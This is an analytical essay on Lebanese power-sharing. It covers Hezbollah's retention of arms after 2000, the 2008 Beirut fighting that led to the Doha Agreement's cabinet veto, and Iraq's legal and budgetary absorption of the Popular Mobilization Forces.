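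According to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the implementation of Security Council resolutions 425* (2000), Lebanon supported its claim to the Shebaa Farms with title deeds, a map dated 1966 and a joint Lebanese-Syrian committee's 1964 finding that the land was Lebanese. Syria's foreign minister backed the claim by telephone. But the UN had ten later maps from Lebanese government bodies, including the defence ministry and the army, that all put the farms in Syria, as did six Syrian maps. The UN therefore drew its withdrawal line with the farms on the Syrian side, but left the two countries free to agree on another border. In June 2000 the Security Council endorsed the UN's finding that Israel had fully withdrawn.

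The timing and the maps suggest that Lebanon and Syria wanted a reason for the conflict to continue, although the title deeds show that the claim had some basis. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan later made the more basic objection that only the Lebanese government had the right to pursue even a valid claim to the farms (Annan, 2005, *Letter dated 26 October 2005 from the Secretary-General*). The label "resistance" merged the question of who owns the land with the separate question of who may go to war for it.

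Israel's departure set off a long debate within Hezbollah about whether to concentrate on Lebanese politics. According to the Mapping Militants Project's *Hezbollah*, the party's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, reportedly consulted Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and the party chose to go on fighting. Its attacks between 2000 and 2006 killed 17 Israeli soldiers and one civilian, far fewer than a full guerrilla war would have, but enough to sustain its case for keeping its weapons.

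### Resolution 1559 and the loss of Syrian protection

In September 2004 the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1559* called on all remaining foreign forces to leave Lebanon and on all militias to disband and disarm. It also supported extending the government's control over the whole country and holding a free presidential election. The Council named neither Syria nor Hezbollah, and set no deadline for disarmament or penalty for refusing.

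Syria left within eight months, mainly because of events in Beirut. In February 2005 a bomb killed Hariri, by then out of office, and huge crowds demanded that Syrian troops leave. (A UN-backed tribunal later convicted members of Hezbollah over the killing.) Syria announced its full withdrawal in April. By October, Annan considered the withdrawal and that summer's free parliamentary elections complete, but the militias still had their weapons and the government still did not control all its territory.

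Syria had protected Hezbollah's weapons, and when it withdrew, no other power had enough troops in Lebanon to take them away. Hezbollah joined the new government in July 2005 after staying out of every earlier cabinet, presumably because it needed its own ministers now that Damascus no longer managed Lebanese politics. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan objected that "operating as a political party and as a militia is contradictory". Mohammed Fneish, Hezbollah's first minister with a portfolio, saw no conflict and argued that defending the country was as much a national duty as serving in its government.

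### Policy statements and talks about a defence strategy

Each new Lebanese cabinet writes a policy statement, on which parliament holds a vote of confidence. The statement is not a law and cannot amend Taif, but it commits the ministers who sign it, so Hezbollah bargained hard over a few words in it. Prime Minister Fouad Siniora's 2005 statement treated the resistance as an expression of the Lebanese people's right to free their land. In 2008 his next cabinet affirmed the right of Lebanon's "people, army and resistance" to liberate the Shebaa Farms and other occupied land. That formula put Hezbollah's force beside the army as if both were national institutions, and the cabinets of 2009 and 2011 kept it. In 2014, after weeks of argument, ministers agreed on wording that affirmed the right of Lebanese citizens to resist occupation but no longer named the resistance as a separate body. No cabinet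 set out to disarm Hezbollah until 2025.

Lebanese leaders moved the harder question of what to do with the weapons into a separate "national dialogue". In remarks that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan quoted in 2005, Hezbollah's leaders said they were ready to discuss any solution that preserved the resistance's ability "to deter and protect". In February 2006 Hezbollah signed a memorandum with the Free Patriotic Movement, Michel Aoun's mainly Christian party. The text, published by the peace-agreement database PA-X, describes carrying arms as a means and "not an objective in itself". It proposes that the Lebanese agree on justifications for keeping the weapons and on the objective conditions for giving them up.

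Both formulas made disarmament harder. Israel could have met a demand for land by withdrawing, but the need for deterrence lasts as long as Israel is a threat. If disarmament requires national consensus, Hezbollah can veto it because its own consent is needed.

The leaders of the main parties began talks in March 2006. They agreed that Palestinian groups should not have weapons outside the refugee camps, which the cabinet had already approved, but they had not settled the question of Hezbollah's weapons when war broke out in July. President Michel Suleiman reopened the talks in 2008 and again in 2012. Hezbollah's opponents wanted the army to command the group's weapons, while Hezbollah offered to coordinate with the army but keep its own command. In June 2012 the participants, including Hezbollah, agreed to keep Lebanon out of regional conflicts. Hezbollah was soon fighting openly for President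 Bashar al-Assad in Syria's civil war, and the talks on a defence strategy produced no agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres later found that this intervention broke Lebanon's official policy of neutrality, and called a party with an unaccountable militia a "fundamental anomaly" in a democratic state, Naharnet reported.

### Resolution 1701 and what came of it

Hezbollah and Israel fought for about a month in the summer of 2006. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1701* (2006) ended the war and was much more specific than the earlier resolution. It called for a zone in the south where only the government and UNIFIL, the UN peacekeeping force, would have armed personnel or weapons. The zone ran from the Blue Line, which the UN had drawn in 2000 to check Israel's withdrawal, north to the Litani river. Lebanon would send 15,000 soldiers there, and UNIFIL could grow to the same number.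 The resolution also repeated the demand that all armed groups disarm and told other states to stop supplying weapons to anyone in Lebanon without the government's permission.

The parties carried out the terms that required only troop movements. The Lebanese army deployed along the southern border for the first time in decades, UNIFIL expanded, and Israel withdrew from nearly all the ground it had taken but kept the northern part of Ghajar, a village that straddles the border. *The Coming Conflict with Hezbollah*, an assessment by the American research institute CSIS, describes the years that followed as the border's calmest in decades.

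Hezbollah did not disarm. It kept forces in the zone, sometimes under the cover of an environmental group called Green Without Borders. After October 2023, CSIS used Hezbollah's own videos to locate at least 17 anti-tank missile attacks launched from within five kilometres of the Blue Line. UNIFIL was unlikely to prevent this. The Security Council had authorised it to stop hostile activity in its area, but its task on weapons was to assist the Lebanese army. It could act against smuggling only if the government asked, and a government that included Hezbollah was unlikely to ask for much. The UN's *Implementation of Security Council resolution 1559 (2004)* (2020) found only "limited progress" after 16 years.

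### How much Hezbollah grew

Most published estimates of Hezbollah's strength come from people with a stake in them. Nasrallah had reason to exaggerate because he wanted to deter Israel, and an analyst quoted by Al-Monitor (2023) doubted his count of his fighters. Kalisky wrote *Precision Missiles, UAVs, and Tens of Thousands of Fighters* (2023) for INSS, an Israeli security institute. The Iran Primer contrasts the highest estimates of the rocket arsenal with a much lower one from the Alma centre, which is also Israeli. The best-known figures for Iranian money come from American officials and from the *Terror Finance Briefing Book* by CSIF, a sanctions research centre in Washington. The National's *Iran pays Hezbollah $700 million a year, US official says* reports a 2018 speech by Sigal Mandelker, a senior US Treasury official.

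| Measure | Date | Estimate | Who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | Mid-1990s | 2,000–3,000 | Picard |
| Fighters | 2021 | 100,000 | Nasrallah; "likely to be inflated", an analyst told Al-Monitor |
| Fighters | October 2023 | 50,000–100,000, including reservists | Kalisky |
| Fighters | Early 2024 | About 30,000 active, up to 20,000 in reserve | CSIS |
| Rockets and missiles | 2005 | More than 12,000 | Hezbollah's leaders, cited by Annan |
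| Rockets and missiles | 2006 | About 15,000 | Reports cited by an analyst in Al-Monitor |
| Rockets and missiles | October 2023 | 150,000–200,000, including mortar bombs | Kalisky |
| Rockets and missiles | Early 2024 | 120,000–200,000 | CSIS, from a range of estimates |
| Rockets and missiles | 2024 | 75,000 | Alma centre, cited by The Iran Primer |
| Iranian funding per year | Early 1990s | $100 million | CSIF |
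| Iranian funding per year | Early 2000s | $200 million | CSIF |
| Iranian funding per year | 2018 | More than $700 million | Mandelker, reported by The National |

Even the lowest recent estimates imply that Hezbollah's arsenal and forces grew rapidly. The Alma centre's estimate of 75,000 rockets is five times the figure for 2006, and CSIS's estimate of 30,000 active fighters is at least ten times Picard's count, although the two may not have used the same definition of a fighter. According to CSIF, Iran cut its funding by 40 per cent when oil prices fell and sanctions tightened, then increased it after Hezbollah began fighting for Assad. According to the US State Department's assessment for 2018, quoted by International Crisis Group, Iran supplied the "overwhelming majority" of Hezbollah's budget, which exposed the party to the sudden shifts in strength that are most dangerous in Powell's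 model.

Lebanon's army did not keep pace with Hezbollah. In 2005 the authorities told the UN that they were cutting the army from 60,000 troops to 40,000. When the army reduced its forces in the south that June, Hezbollah strengthened its own presence there, and the army restored its positions only after the UN complained. The financial crisis that began in 2019 weakened the army further.

The sectarian shares of seats did not change. Shia deputies held 27 seats in both 1992 and 2023. Hezbollah went from eight seats to 13 through gains within the Shia quota and from allied lists.

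The rocket figures are a poor guide to Hezbollah's coercive power inside Lebanon, because long-range missiles are of little use in domestic disputes such as who controls a ministry. Trained infantry matters much more at home, and Hezbollah sent nearly 10,000 fighters to Syria, where they learned to manoeuvre in large units with artillery support. The rockets instead gave Hezbollah the ability to draw the whole country into a war with Israel.

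### The arguments about the weapons, and the war of 2006

Hezbollah argues that it needs its weapons because the Lebanese state is weak. The UN Security Council called on Israel to leave Lebanon in 1978, but Israeli troops were still there in 2000, when they left under guerrilla pressure, without a treaty and without the Lebanese army having fought for the land. Hezbollah's supporters conclude that small, hidden units can deter Israel, while a regular army without modern air defences would not survive the first days of a war. They add that Israeli attacks most endanger the Shia of the south, who lived through two decades of bombardment and whom the state had long neglected. Lebanon's sectarian quotas still under-represent the Shia, so many of them see little reason to leave their safety to a cabinet in which others have most of the votes.

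Hezbollah's opponents reply that it decides on war for everyone, although the Taif Agreement leaves that decision to two thirds of the cabinet. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the same complaint when he urged Lebanon to take back the decision, according to L'Orient Today's *Guterres calls on Lebanon to 'reclaim decision of war and peace'* (2025). Opponents also point out that a promise to disarm once the army can face Israel alone has no realistic end date, because Lebanon will not match Israel's forces in the foreseeable future.

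The 2006 war is the best test of both positions. On 12 July, Hezbollah fighters attacked an Israeli patrol across the border. The raid and the failed pursuit that followed left eight Israeli soldiers dead and two captured. A decision for war needed 16 votes in Siniora's 24-member cabinet. The Shia alliance that included Hezbollah had five ministers, and nobody consulted the other 19 ministers. The government said it had not known about the raid and did not endorse it. By CSIS's count, the war killed more than 100 Israelis and around 500 Hezbollah fighters. It also killed many Lebanese civilians and drove hundreds of thousands of people from their homes.

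Hezbollah's military claim held up well. Its rocket crews could set up, fire and scatter in less than 28 seconds, and they kept firing throughout the war despite an air campaign against their launchers. Its anti-tank missiles penetrated about 20 Israeli tanks. The Lebanese army could not have fought this way. Many Israelis regarded the war as a failure.

Hezbollah's 12,000 or more missiles did not deter Israel from responding to the group's 2006 raid with a full-scale war. Nasrallah said afterwards that he would not have ordered the operation if he had known it would lead to war. His admission strongly supports the case against letting Hezbollah keep its weapons, because one man had misjudged a decision that the constitution gives to the cabinet, and no minister outside his party had a chance to question it. A cabinet could have misjudged Israel too, but supporters of the raid would have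 had to persuade ministers whose voters wanted no part in the fight.

The calm after 2006 gives some support to Hezbollah's case for keeping its weapons, though it is hard to say how much. Israel had reason to fear the growing arsenal, but Hezbollah also had reason to fear another war, partly because it would lose support among other Lebanese, so each side deterred the other. The calm ended on 8 October 2023, when Hezbollah began firing at Israeli positions in support of Hamas, again without a cabinet decision. Within a few months about 75,000 people had fled southern Lebanon, many of them from the Shia towns that the weapons were supposed to protect.

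## How fighting in May 2008 produced a cabinet veto

The 2006 war also began the dispute through which Hezbollah and its allies won a cabinet veto. Their main opponents, the March 14 alliance, had won the 2005 election after Syria's troops left. The alliance included Prime Minister Fouad Siniora and Saad Hariri, son of the murdered prime minister. After the war, its leaders demanded that only the army defend the country. Thousands more soldiers and peacekeepers were now stationed around Hezbollah in the south. According to International Crisis Group's *Lebanon at a Tripwire* (2006), Hezbollah responded by shifting the dispute to Beirut, where it sought a change of government that would protect it from disarmament.

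### Six resignations, three too few

In autumn 2006 Hezbollah and Amal held five of the 24 seats in Siniora's cabinet. They were willing to keep Siniora as prime minister and let March 14 have most ministries, according to MERIP, a research group that covers the Middle East. But they wanted a third of the seats for the opposition, which included their Christian ally Michel Aoun. Siniora refused, arguing that a "blocking minority" would make decisions impossible.

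Two articles of the constitution explain why a third mattered. Article 65 contains the two-thirds rule for major decisions and requires two thirds of the cabinet's members to attend for it to meet. Under Article 69, the cabinet falls if it loses more than a third of the members it started with. In a cabinet of 24, nine ministers can therefore block a major decision or bring down the cabinet by resigning.

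The opposition's lack of seats became urgent on 10 November 2006, when the UN sent the government draft rules for a tribunal to try Rafik al-Hariri's killers. A treaty would establish the tribunal, and the constitution classes treaties as major issues. The Los Angeles Times' *Hezbollah, allies quit Lebanon Cabinet posts* (2006) reported that Hezbollah and its allies lacked the votes to block it. Their five ministers resigned on 11 November but denied that the tribunal was the reason. A sixth minister, Yacoub Sarraf, an ally of President Émile Lahoud, resigned on 13 November, shortly before the cabinet met, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Cabinet resignation deepens Lebanese political crisis* (2006). The remaining ministers approved the draft that day.

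Some weeks later Mahmoud Komati, a member of Hezbollah's political bureau, gave another reason for wanting a third of the seats. He told the Associated Press that the majority would then "not be able to impose its decision" on disarmament, according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank. Crisis Group thought the tribunal mattered less to Hezbollah than to Syria, whose leaders feared its verdict and whose help Hezbollah needed to get new weapons. The tribunal later convicted members of Hezbollah, so the party may have had more at stake than Crisis Group supposed.

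Article 69 also gave the ministers still in the cabinet reason to fear for their lives. Gunmen killed the industry minister, Pierre Gemayel, on 21 November. Siniora had refused to accept the six resignations, but if they counted, the cabinet had now lost seven members and would fall if it lost two more. The remaining ministers moved into the Serail, the government's headquarters, for protection.

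### Eighteen months without a deal

The opposition argued that a cabinet with no Shia ministers had no right to govern, even though too few ministers had resigned to bring it down. Lahoud agreed and rejected the tribunal treaty. Nabih Berri, Amal's leader and the speaker of parliament, refused to convene parliament to vote on it. Together they blocked the treaty in Lebanon, but the UN Security Council set up the tribunal anyway in 2007.

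From 1 December 2006 the opposition also tried to pressure the government by bringing several hundred thousand people to central Beirut for demonstrations, and its supporters camped near the Serail. A general strike in January 2007 turned into fighting between Sunnis and Shia. Hezbollah called off the strike because it preferred a paralysed government to a sectarian war that would distract it from Israel and make it look like just another militia. Lahoud's term ended that November, and the presidency stayed empty because the two camps could not agree on terms for replacing him.

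The Arab League had come close to a compromise in December 2006. It proposed a cabinet of 30, with 19 ministers from March 14, ten from the opposition and one neutral minister who could not resign or vote on sensitive matters. This would have left March 14 one vote short of the 20 it needed for a major decision, and the opposition one minister short of the 11 it needed to bring the cabinet down. The talks failed, and 18 months after the resignations the opposition still had no veto.

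### The telephone network and the airport

During those months an unwritten bargain limited the violence. March 14 politicians denounced Hezbollah's weapons but took no practical steps against them, and Hezbollah promised to use them only against Israel. *Hizbollah's Weapons Turn Inward* (International Crisis Group, 2008) describes how two cabinet decisions on 6 May 2008 ended that bargain.

In one decision, the cabinet removed General Wafiq Shuqayr as head of security at Beirut airport. Days earlier Walid Jumblatt, the Druze leader of the Progressive Socialist Party and a member of March 14, had announced that a hidden camera was monitoring a runway used by March 14 politicians. Assassins had killed several of their colleagues since 2005, and the politicians feared that Hezbollah was tracking their movements with Shuqayr's help. Hezbollah dismissed the accusation. Its reaction suggested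 to Crisis Group that Shuqayr was important to Hezbollah's control of the airport, through which people and probably smuggled goods passed.

The other decision concerned Hezbollah's private landline network, which linked its base in Beirut's southern suburbs with the Shia south and east. The government had known about the network for years but now objected that Hezbollah was extending it into Christian and Druze areas, where Hezbollah or Syria might use it to spy on other Lebanese. The cabinet declared the network illegal and planned to refer the matter to the courts.

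Hezbollah's leaders credited the network with much of their success in 2006, because Israel had failed to intercept their orders. On 8 May Hassan Nasrallah called it "the most important part of the weapons of the resistance", according to PBS News Hour's *Clashes Erupt as Hezbollah Chief Claims 'War'* (2008). If he was right about its military value, a court order to dismantle it would have partly disarmed Hezbollah.

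Ministers from Jumblatt's party and the Lebanese Forces had pressed hardest for the decisions, and foreign governments had long urged the cabinet to do something about Hezbollah. March 14 leaders expected a mild response, but an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment (2008) concludes that the government badly misjudged how far Hezbollah would go. The misjudgement is understandable, since Hezbollah had backed away from sectarian fighting in January 2007, but at that time it was asking for cabinet seats, while in May 2008 it was defending its ability to fight Israel.

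### The seizure of west Beirut

On 7 May a trade union federation held a strike over the minimum wage. Hezbollah, Amal and their allies used it to block main roads and close the airport. The next day Nasrallah called the cabinet's decisions a declaration of war and said Hezbollah would defend "our weapons with our weapons". Heavy fighting began within minutes of his speech.

Fighters from Hezbollah, Amal and the small Syrian Social Nationalist Party took west Beirut in less than 12 hours. The area included the Serail, the homes of Hariri and Jumblatt, and many of the Sunni voters who supported Hariri's party, the Future Movement. The party's militiamen had little chance. A resident of one party stronghold told Crisis Group that it had only 1,500 defenders, armed with pistols. The attackers looted or burned the party's media offices and forced them to close. In several places they abused Sunni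 religious symbols, though witnesses blamed Amal's men for this more than Hezbollah's.

The army guarded the Serail and the leaders' homes but did not try to stop the takeover. It took charge of some districts after Hezbollah captured them, which may have freed Hezbollah's fighters to advance elsewhere. Its commanders feared that soldiers from different communities would turn on one another if ordered to fight, as they had during the civil war. The army's commander, Michel Suleiman, may also have had a personal motive, since he was the leading compromise candidate for president and needed the opposition's consent. About 120 Sunni officers later offered to resign over the army's inaction, but nearly all changed their minds. Siniora's government had a majority in both cabinet and parliament but no force it could send against Hezbollah.

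Crisis Group saw little evidence that Hezbollah wanted to seize the state. Hezbollah's fighters could have overthrown the government, but they left it in office. One opposition figure had explained the difficulty in 2007: "the problem is not to take power, but what to do with it." Hezbollah had enough force to overturn a cabinet decision, but not to govern the country. Every other community in Lebanon would have opposed a government it installed by force, and almost no foreign state would have recognized one.

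Most of the deaths came outside the capital, after west Beirut had fallen. Hezbollah and its allies fought Jumblatt's supporters in the Druze areas of Mount Lebanon, and Sunni and Alawite districts fought each other in the northern city of Tripoli. Human Rights Watch counted at least 71 dead in the first two weeks, including at least 14 civilians. Another 40 or more died in Tripoli over the next three months, bringing the total to at least 110. Reuters had already put the number above 80 by 14 May, which suggests 71 is cautious. Both sides attacked civilians, and government supporters killed captured opposition fighters in the northern town of Halba.

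On 14 May the cabinet revoked both decisions. The next day an Arab League delegation led by Qatar's prime minister announced a truce, under which the parties would withdraw their gunmen, reopen the airport and resume talks. Their leaders then flew to Doha, the Qatari capital.

### What the leaders signed in Doha

Lebanon's rival parties signed a short agreement on 21 May. The *Doha Agreement 'On the Results of the Lebanese National Dialogue Conference'* (2008) called for parliament to meet within 24 hours to elect Suleiman president, which it did four days later. It also set up a national unity cabinet of 30 ministers, with 16 from the majority, 11 from the opposition and three chosen by the president. All parties promised "not to resign or obstruct the government's actions", yet 11 was the minimum number of ministers the opposition needed to block cabinet decisions or bring down the government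 by resigning.

The agreement also restored most of the small electoral districts of a 1960 law and divided Beirut into three. Christian parties had wanted small districts so that Christian voters could elect their own deputies without depending on Muslim allies. Ynet's *Hizbullah gets veto power in unity government* counted the change as a gain for Hezbollah, because March 14 had won under the previous election law. But March 14 won again in June 2009, and the new districts left the number of Shia seats unchanged.

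The parties repeated a promise from the truce not to use arms for political gain. They also prohibited the use of weapons "in any dispute whatsoever and under any circumstances" and agreed to restrict "security and military authority over Lebanese nationals and residents" to the state. That wording covers force used against people in Lebanon, so Hezbollah could still claim that its rockets were for use against Israel and fell outside the clause.

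The text does not mention Hezbollah or its telephone network. It required no one to hand over weapons and set no limit on arsenals, no timetable and no penalty for breaking the ban. The leaders left the relationship between the state and "the various groups" to a later dialogue under the new president. According to the Washington Institute's *Lebanese Crisis Ends*, the government had wanted to discuss Hezbollah's weapons, but Hezbollah and the Qatari mediators prevented any serious discussion.

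The omission was partly deliberate, and there was a case for it. International Crisis Group had argued in *Hizbollah and the Lebanese Crisis* (2007), and again during the May fighting, that the Lebanese should put off disarmament and first agree on strict rules for how Hezbollah could use its weapons. Its 2008 proposal would have limited the weapons to defence against a foreign attack and frozen every party's military build-up. The leaders in Doha accepted the delay and a ban on domestic use, but left out the freeze and the limit to defence. Soon afterwards Nasrallah called for a "liberation strategy" for the Shebaa Farms alongside the national defence strategy already under discussion. A US embassy cable in Scoop's *Cablegate* describes this as a new condition to justify the weapons.

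### Why 11 ministers could block and ten could not

In a cabinet of 30, a major decision needs the support of two thirds of the ministers, or 20, so 11 ministers can block it but ten cannot. The number is also 11 under Article 69, because a cabinet of 30 falls when it loses more than ten members. In a cabinet of any size, the smallest group that can block a major decision is a third of the ministers, rounded down, plus one.

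| Cabinet | Ministers | Votes for a major decision | Ministers needed to block it or bring the cabinet down | Opposition ministers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formed in 2005 | 24 | 16 | 9 | 6, including Sarraf |
| Arab League proposal, 2006 | 30 | 20 | 11 | 10 |
| Agreed at Doha, 2008 | 30 | 20 | 11 | 11 |
| Formed in 2009 | 30 | 20 | 11 | 10, with 5 more chosen by the president |

These thresholds assume that every minister can vote. Under the Arab League's proposal, the neutral minister could not vote on sensitive matters, so ten opponents would have been enough to stop a major decision, though not to bring down the cabinet.

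The quorum rule extended the Doha veto to every cabinet decision. March 14's 16 ministers were a majority and could outvote the opposition's 11 on ordinary business, such as a routine contract. But the cabinet could meet only if 20 ministers were present, and if the 11 stayed away together, only 19 remained.

Hezbollah held only a few ministries in any cabinet of the period, and the rest of the opposition's 11 seats went to Amal, Aoun's party and smaller allies. A boycott or resignation would have failed if a single ally had refused to join. International Crisis Group's *The New Lebanese Equation* (2008) argues that Doha put Lebanon's Christians in a position to play a decisive role again. One reason is that Hezbollah needed Aoun's ministers for its veto, so it had to keep him satisfied.

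The Doha Agreement promised the opposition 11 seats in one cabinet. The constitution doesn't entitle any group to more than a third of the ministers, so the parties had to bargain over the seats again for every later cabinet.

### How the opposition used its veto

Forming the new cabinet took until July 2008. According to MERIP's *Lebanon's Post-Doha Political Theater* (2008), the opposition continued to issue ultimatums, now as threats to stay out of government. AsiaNews (2008) reported that Suleiman planned to raise Hezbollah's disarmament with the cabinet once it was formed. All major decisions needed 20 votes, so the majority could not have ordered disarmament without at least one opposition vote.

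After March 14 won the 2009 election, the parties negotiated for five months over another unity cabinet. Saad Hariri became prime minister that November, with 15 ministers from the majority, ten from the opposition and five chosen by Suleiman. Hariri's side no longer had a majority of its own, and the opposition was one minister short of a veto, so the president's five ministers would decide close votes.

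The tribunal soon divided this cabinet too. By late 2010 many Lebanese expected it to indict members of Hezbollah, and the opposition wanted Hariri to end the state's cooperation with it. Saudi Arabia and Syria tried to arrange a compromise but failed. On 12 January 2011 the ten opposition ministers resigned. Gebran Bassil, a minister from Aoun's party, accused Hariri of giving in to "foreign and American pressures", WBUR (2011) reported. Adnan Sayyed Hussein, one of the president's five ministers, then became the eleventh to resign, which brought down the cabinet.

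The same parties resigned from the cabinet over the same tribunal in 2006 and 2011. Siniora's cabinet lasted another 18 months after six ministers resigned in 2006. The resignation of 11 ministers in 2011 brought down Hariri's cabinet in a day, and Hezbollah's fighters did not have to use force.

The veto did not get the opposition what it wanted from the tribunal, however. The Security Council had created the court, so no Lebanese minister could close it, and it indicted members of Hezbollah later that year. The resignations also did not decide who would replace Hariri. The opposition needed a majority in parliament for that, and it got one when Jumblatt changed sides with enough of his deputies to make Najib Mikati prime minister. Jumblatt's supporters had fought Hezbollah in May 2008, and fear of another fight may have influenced him, but he was also known for moving toward whichever side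 was winning.

### What Hezbollah still needed its weapons for

A blocking third can stop a decision or end a government, but it cannot get anything approved. It also works poorly against decisions the cabinet has already made. In May 2008 Hezbollah used force to make a hostile cabinet reverse two decisions, which 11 opposition ministers could not have done by voting. But if the opposition had held 11 seats in a cabinet of 30 on 6 May, its ministers might have prevented the decisions by staying away from the meeting and denying it a quorum.

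The weapons also affected how many seats the opposition received. Whenever the parties formed a cabinet, March 14's leaders had to consider what might happen if they refused a third of the seats to an alliance whose fighters had recently occupied their neighbourhoods. The opposition's share did not depend on force alone, because Aoun's large bloc of Christian deputies gave it a claim to many of those seats. But force mattered enough that, after war had badly weakened Hezbollah, the cabinet of February 2025 took office without a blocking third for the party and its allies.

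Using its weapons hurt Hezbollah politically. Crisis Group found that people outside Hezbollah's own community increasingly saw it as a Shia militia that had broken its promise never to fight other Lebanese. Aoun's party was embarrassed, and many Sunnis wanted to rearm or turned to more radical groups. The resignations of 2011 angered March 14's supporters but did much less damage of this kind. Hezbollah therefore had good reason to rely on the veto in ordinary disputes and keep its weapons for those the veto could not settle.

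### Whether Doha prevented a war or rewarded one

On one view, the Doha agreement prevented a civil war by giving the opposition a share of power closer to its strength. By 2008 Hezbollah could expect to gain more by fighting than its rivals were offering, and the extra ministers made a deal at least as attractive as fighting. Events after the agreement support this view. The opposition took down its protest camp, parliament elected a president and the 2009 election took place on time. Human Rights Watch judged that Lebanon had "pulled back from the brink of civil war". But the United Nations reported further deadly clashes around Tripoli, and a bomb there in August killed 15 people, ten of them soldiers.

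The order of events makes the veto's role in ending the fighting less certain. The cabinet revoked its two decisions a week before the Doha agreement, and the truce of 15 May already provided for the gunmen to withdraw. The fighting in Beirut was largely over, so March 14 did not have to concede 11 ministers to stop it. But the concession may have been needed to prevent more fighting, since militiamen still controlled much of west Beirut when the truce was announced and the dispute over the government was no closer to a solution.

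The opposing view is that March 14 rewarded Hezbollah for using force, and that other parties would almost certainly learn from this. Eighteen months of demonstrations, a sit-in and a strike had not won the opposition a veto, but it had one two weeks after the fighting began. The Washington Institute judged that Hezbollah got its highest priority and made no real concession on its weapons.

The Transatlantic Institute (2008), an advocacy group, disputed that March 14 had surrendered, arguing that Hezbollah's military victory was incomplete and that Doha was a truce that let both camps limit their losses until the next election. March 14 kept the premiership and a majority of the cabinet, and the opposition received only one minister more than the Arab League had proposed in 2006. But that extra minister gave the opposition the power to bring down the government, which the League had deliberately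 withheld in its proposal.

Hezbollah's later restraint is consistent with either view of how well force worked in 2008. In 2011 the party resigned from the cabinet instead of using force again, which might suggest that force had been less effective than it seemed. But rivals who remember one attack may give way without a second.

The case that Doha rewarded force is stronger, because the timing is hard to explain otherwise. Even so, March 14's leaders were not necessarily wrong to sign. By 21 May they had lost west Beirut, the army would not fight for them and they had no better offer. Their more avoidable mistakes came earlier. They turned down a compromise on seats while they still had something to trade for it, and they challenged the telephone network without a way to enforce their decision.

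They might still have asked for more in return for the veto, such as a freeze on new weapons or an outside body to judge whether a party had broken the ban on using arms at home. Hezbollah would probably have refused both, and it is unclear who would have enforced them. The agreement only gave the Arab League the tasks of registering the text and taking part in the dialogue that followed.

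## How Iraq pays the Popular Mobilization Forces without fully commanding them

Iraq's governments brought the factions' fighters into the state, whereas Hezbollah's rivals at Doha gave its alliance a veto and left its army outside the state. Iraq put the fighters on the government payroll, recognized the Popular Mobilization Forces (PMF) in law, made the prime minister their commander-in-chief, and by 2023 was budgeting for 238,000 members. But the factions kept their own leaders, who usually got their way when they disagreed with a prime minister.

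### From a call for volunteers to a law

*Honored, Not Contained* (Knights, Malik and Al-Tamimi, 2020) traces the PMF to Nouri al-Maliki, then prime minister. In 2013 Maliki started using men from existing militias, including Kataib Hezbollah and Asaib Ahl al-Haq, as unpaid auxiliaries around Baghdad, and in April 2014 he told his office to plan a larger popular army. On 11 June, after Mosul fell, his cabinet gave him the power to organise, fund and supply volunteers. Iraqis commonly date the PMF instead to Grand Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani's call for volunteers that month.

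Two days later, Sistani issued a different call through his representative in Karbala, who told worshippers that men able to bear arms should join the security forces, meaning the existing army and police. Sistani has never used the PMF's name. But the army was collapsing, and thousands of volunteers queued to join the factions.

The defence ministry set up its own small volunteer force, with a budget for about 2,000 posts, but bureaucratic obstacles held up salaries for years and some 15,000 people joined and left. Knights and colleagues think this may be why the units loyal to Sistani registered with the PMF Commission, the body in the prime minister's office that runs the PMF, rather than with the ministry.

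Haider al-Abadi, who succeeded Maliki in 2014, first tried to create a national guard recruited province by province. Sunni parties wanted the provinces to command it, but Shia parties feared this would break up the country and insisted that the prime minister take command. Parliament never passed the bill. That left Abadi paying tens of thousands of men whom the constitution arguably banned, since Article 9 prohibits militias outside the armed forces. In February 2016 he issued Order 91, which declared the PMF "an independent military formation" within the armed forces. It was the first document to put the fighters under any discipline, 20 months after the cabinet had started to organise them. The brigades had three months to bring their fighters under military law and cut the fighters' ties to political parties.

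Parliament turned the order into Law 40 that November. Shia and Kurdish parties passed it, and Sunni leaders called for its reversal (Momayezi and Anagnostos 2016, *Iraq Situation Report*). Under the law, the PMF reports directly to the commander-in-chief, and its members may not take part in politics but are exempt from the army's rules on age and education (Saliba 2016, *Iraq*). Two other clauses should have strengthened civilian control: only the prime minister may move PMF units between provinces, and parliament must approve division commanders. But the PMF had no divisions, so parliament had no division commanders to approve. The law also did not define the PMF's mission, and no later order had done so by 2020.

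Despite the ban on politics, several PMF officials ran in the next election, in May 2018. One senior leader told Mansour (2021), in *Networks of power*, that he had exchanged his army fatigues for a suit. A separate 2015 law forbids parties to work with armed groups, but the factions got around it by giving their parties different names from the armed groups. Qais al-Khazali, for example, led both Asaib Ahl al-Haq and its party, Sadiqoun.

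### The orders of 2018 and 2019

Abadi and his successor, Adil Abdul-Mahdi, then issued four orders that went into much more detail.

| Order | What it required | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Order 85, March 2018 | Pay equal to the defence ministry's; age, health and education tests; civilian jobs for men who failed them | Fighters re-registered for higher pay, but almost nobody left the force |
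| Order 237, July 2019 | An end to faction names, party ties, private offices and private checkpoints by 31 July | The PMF's chairman reported progress and asked for two more months |
| Order 328, September 2019 | The Joint Operations Command in Baghdad to direct the PMF and control the choice of brigade commanders | The PMF went on changing its own commanders |
| Order 331, September 2019 | More than 60 brigades to merge into about 23; the deputy chairman's powers to pass to several people | Unfinished when the deputy chairman died in January 2020 |

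Order 237 came closest to full integration. Under it, factions could either join the armed forces, giving up their names and political leaders, or become ordinary parties without weapons. Two days before the deadline, the PMF's chairman, Falih al-Fayyadh, wrote to Abdul-Mahdi that he had abolished the provincial offices, shut the "economic" ones and begun merging units. The government never published the annexes containing the details. Knights and colleagues found that progress was hard to assess and appeared minimal.

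Abu Mahdi al-Muhandis, the deputy chairman whose powers were at stake, had founded Kataib Hezbollah and ran the PMF in practice. It is unclear whether Order 331 would have weakened him. Knights and colleagues point out that it would have given the chairman control of finance, internal security and other departments. But according to Mansour, Muhandis saw the order as a legal basis for bringing the factions under one hierarchy, which he presumably expected to lead. An American air strike killed him and the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani before the order's effect on his power became clear. Parliament was still debating a replacement for Law 40 in July 2025, according to Shafaq News' *Iraqi parliament holds second reading of PMF Law* (2025).

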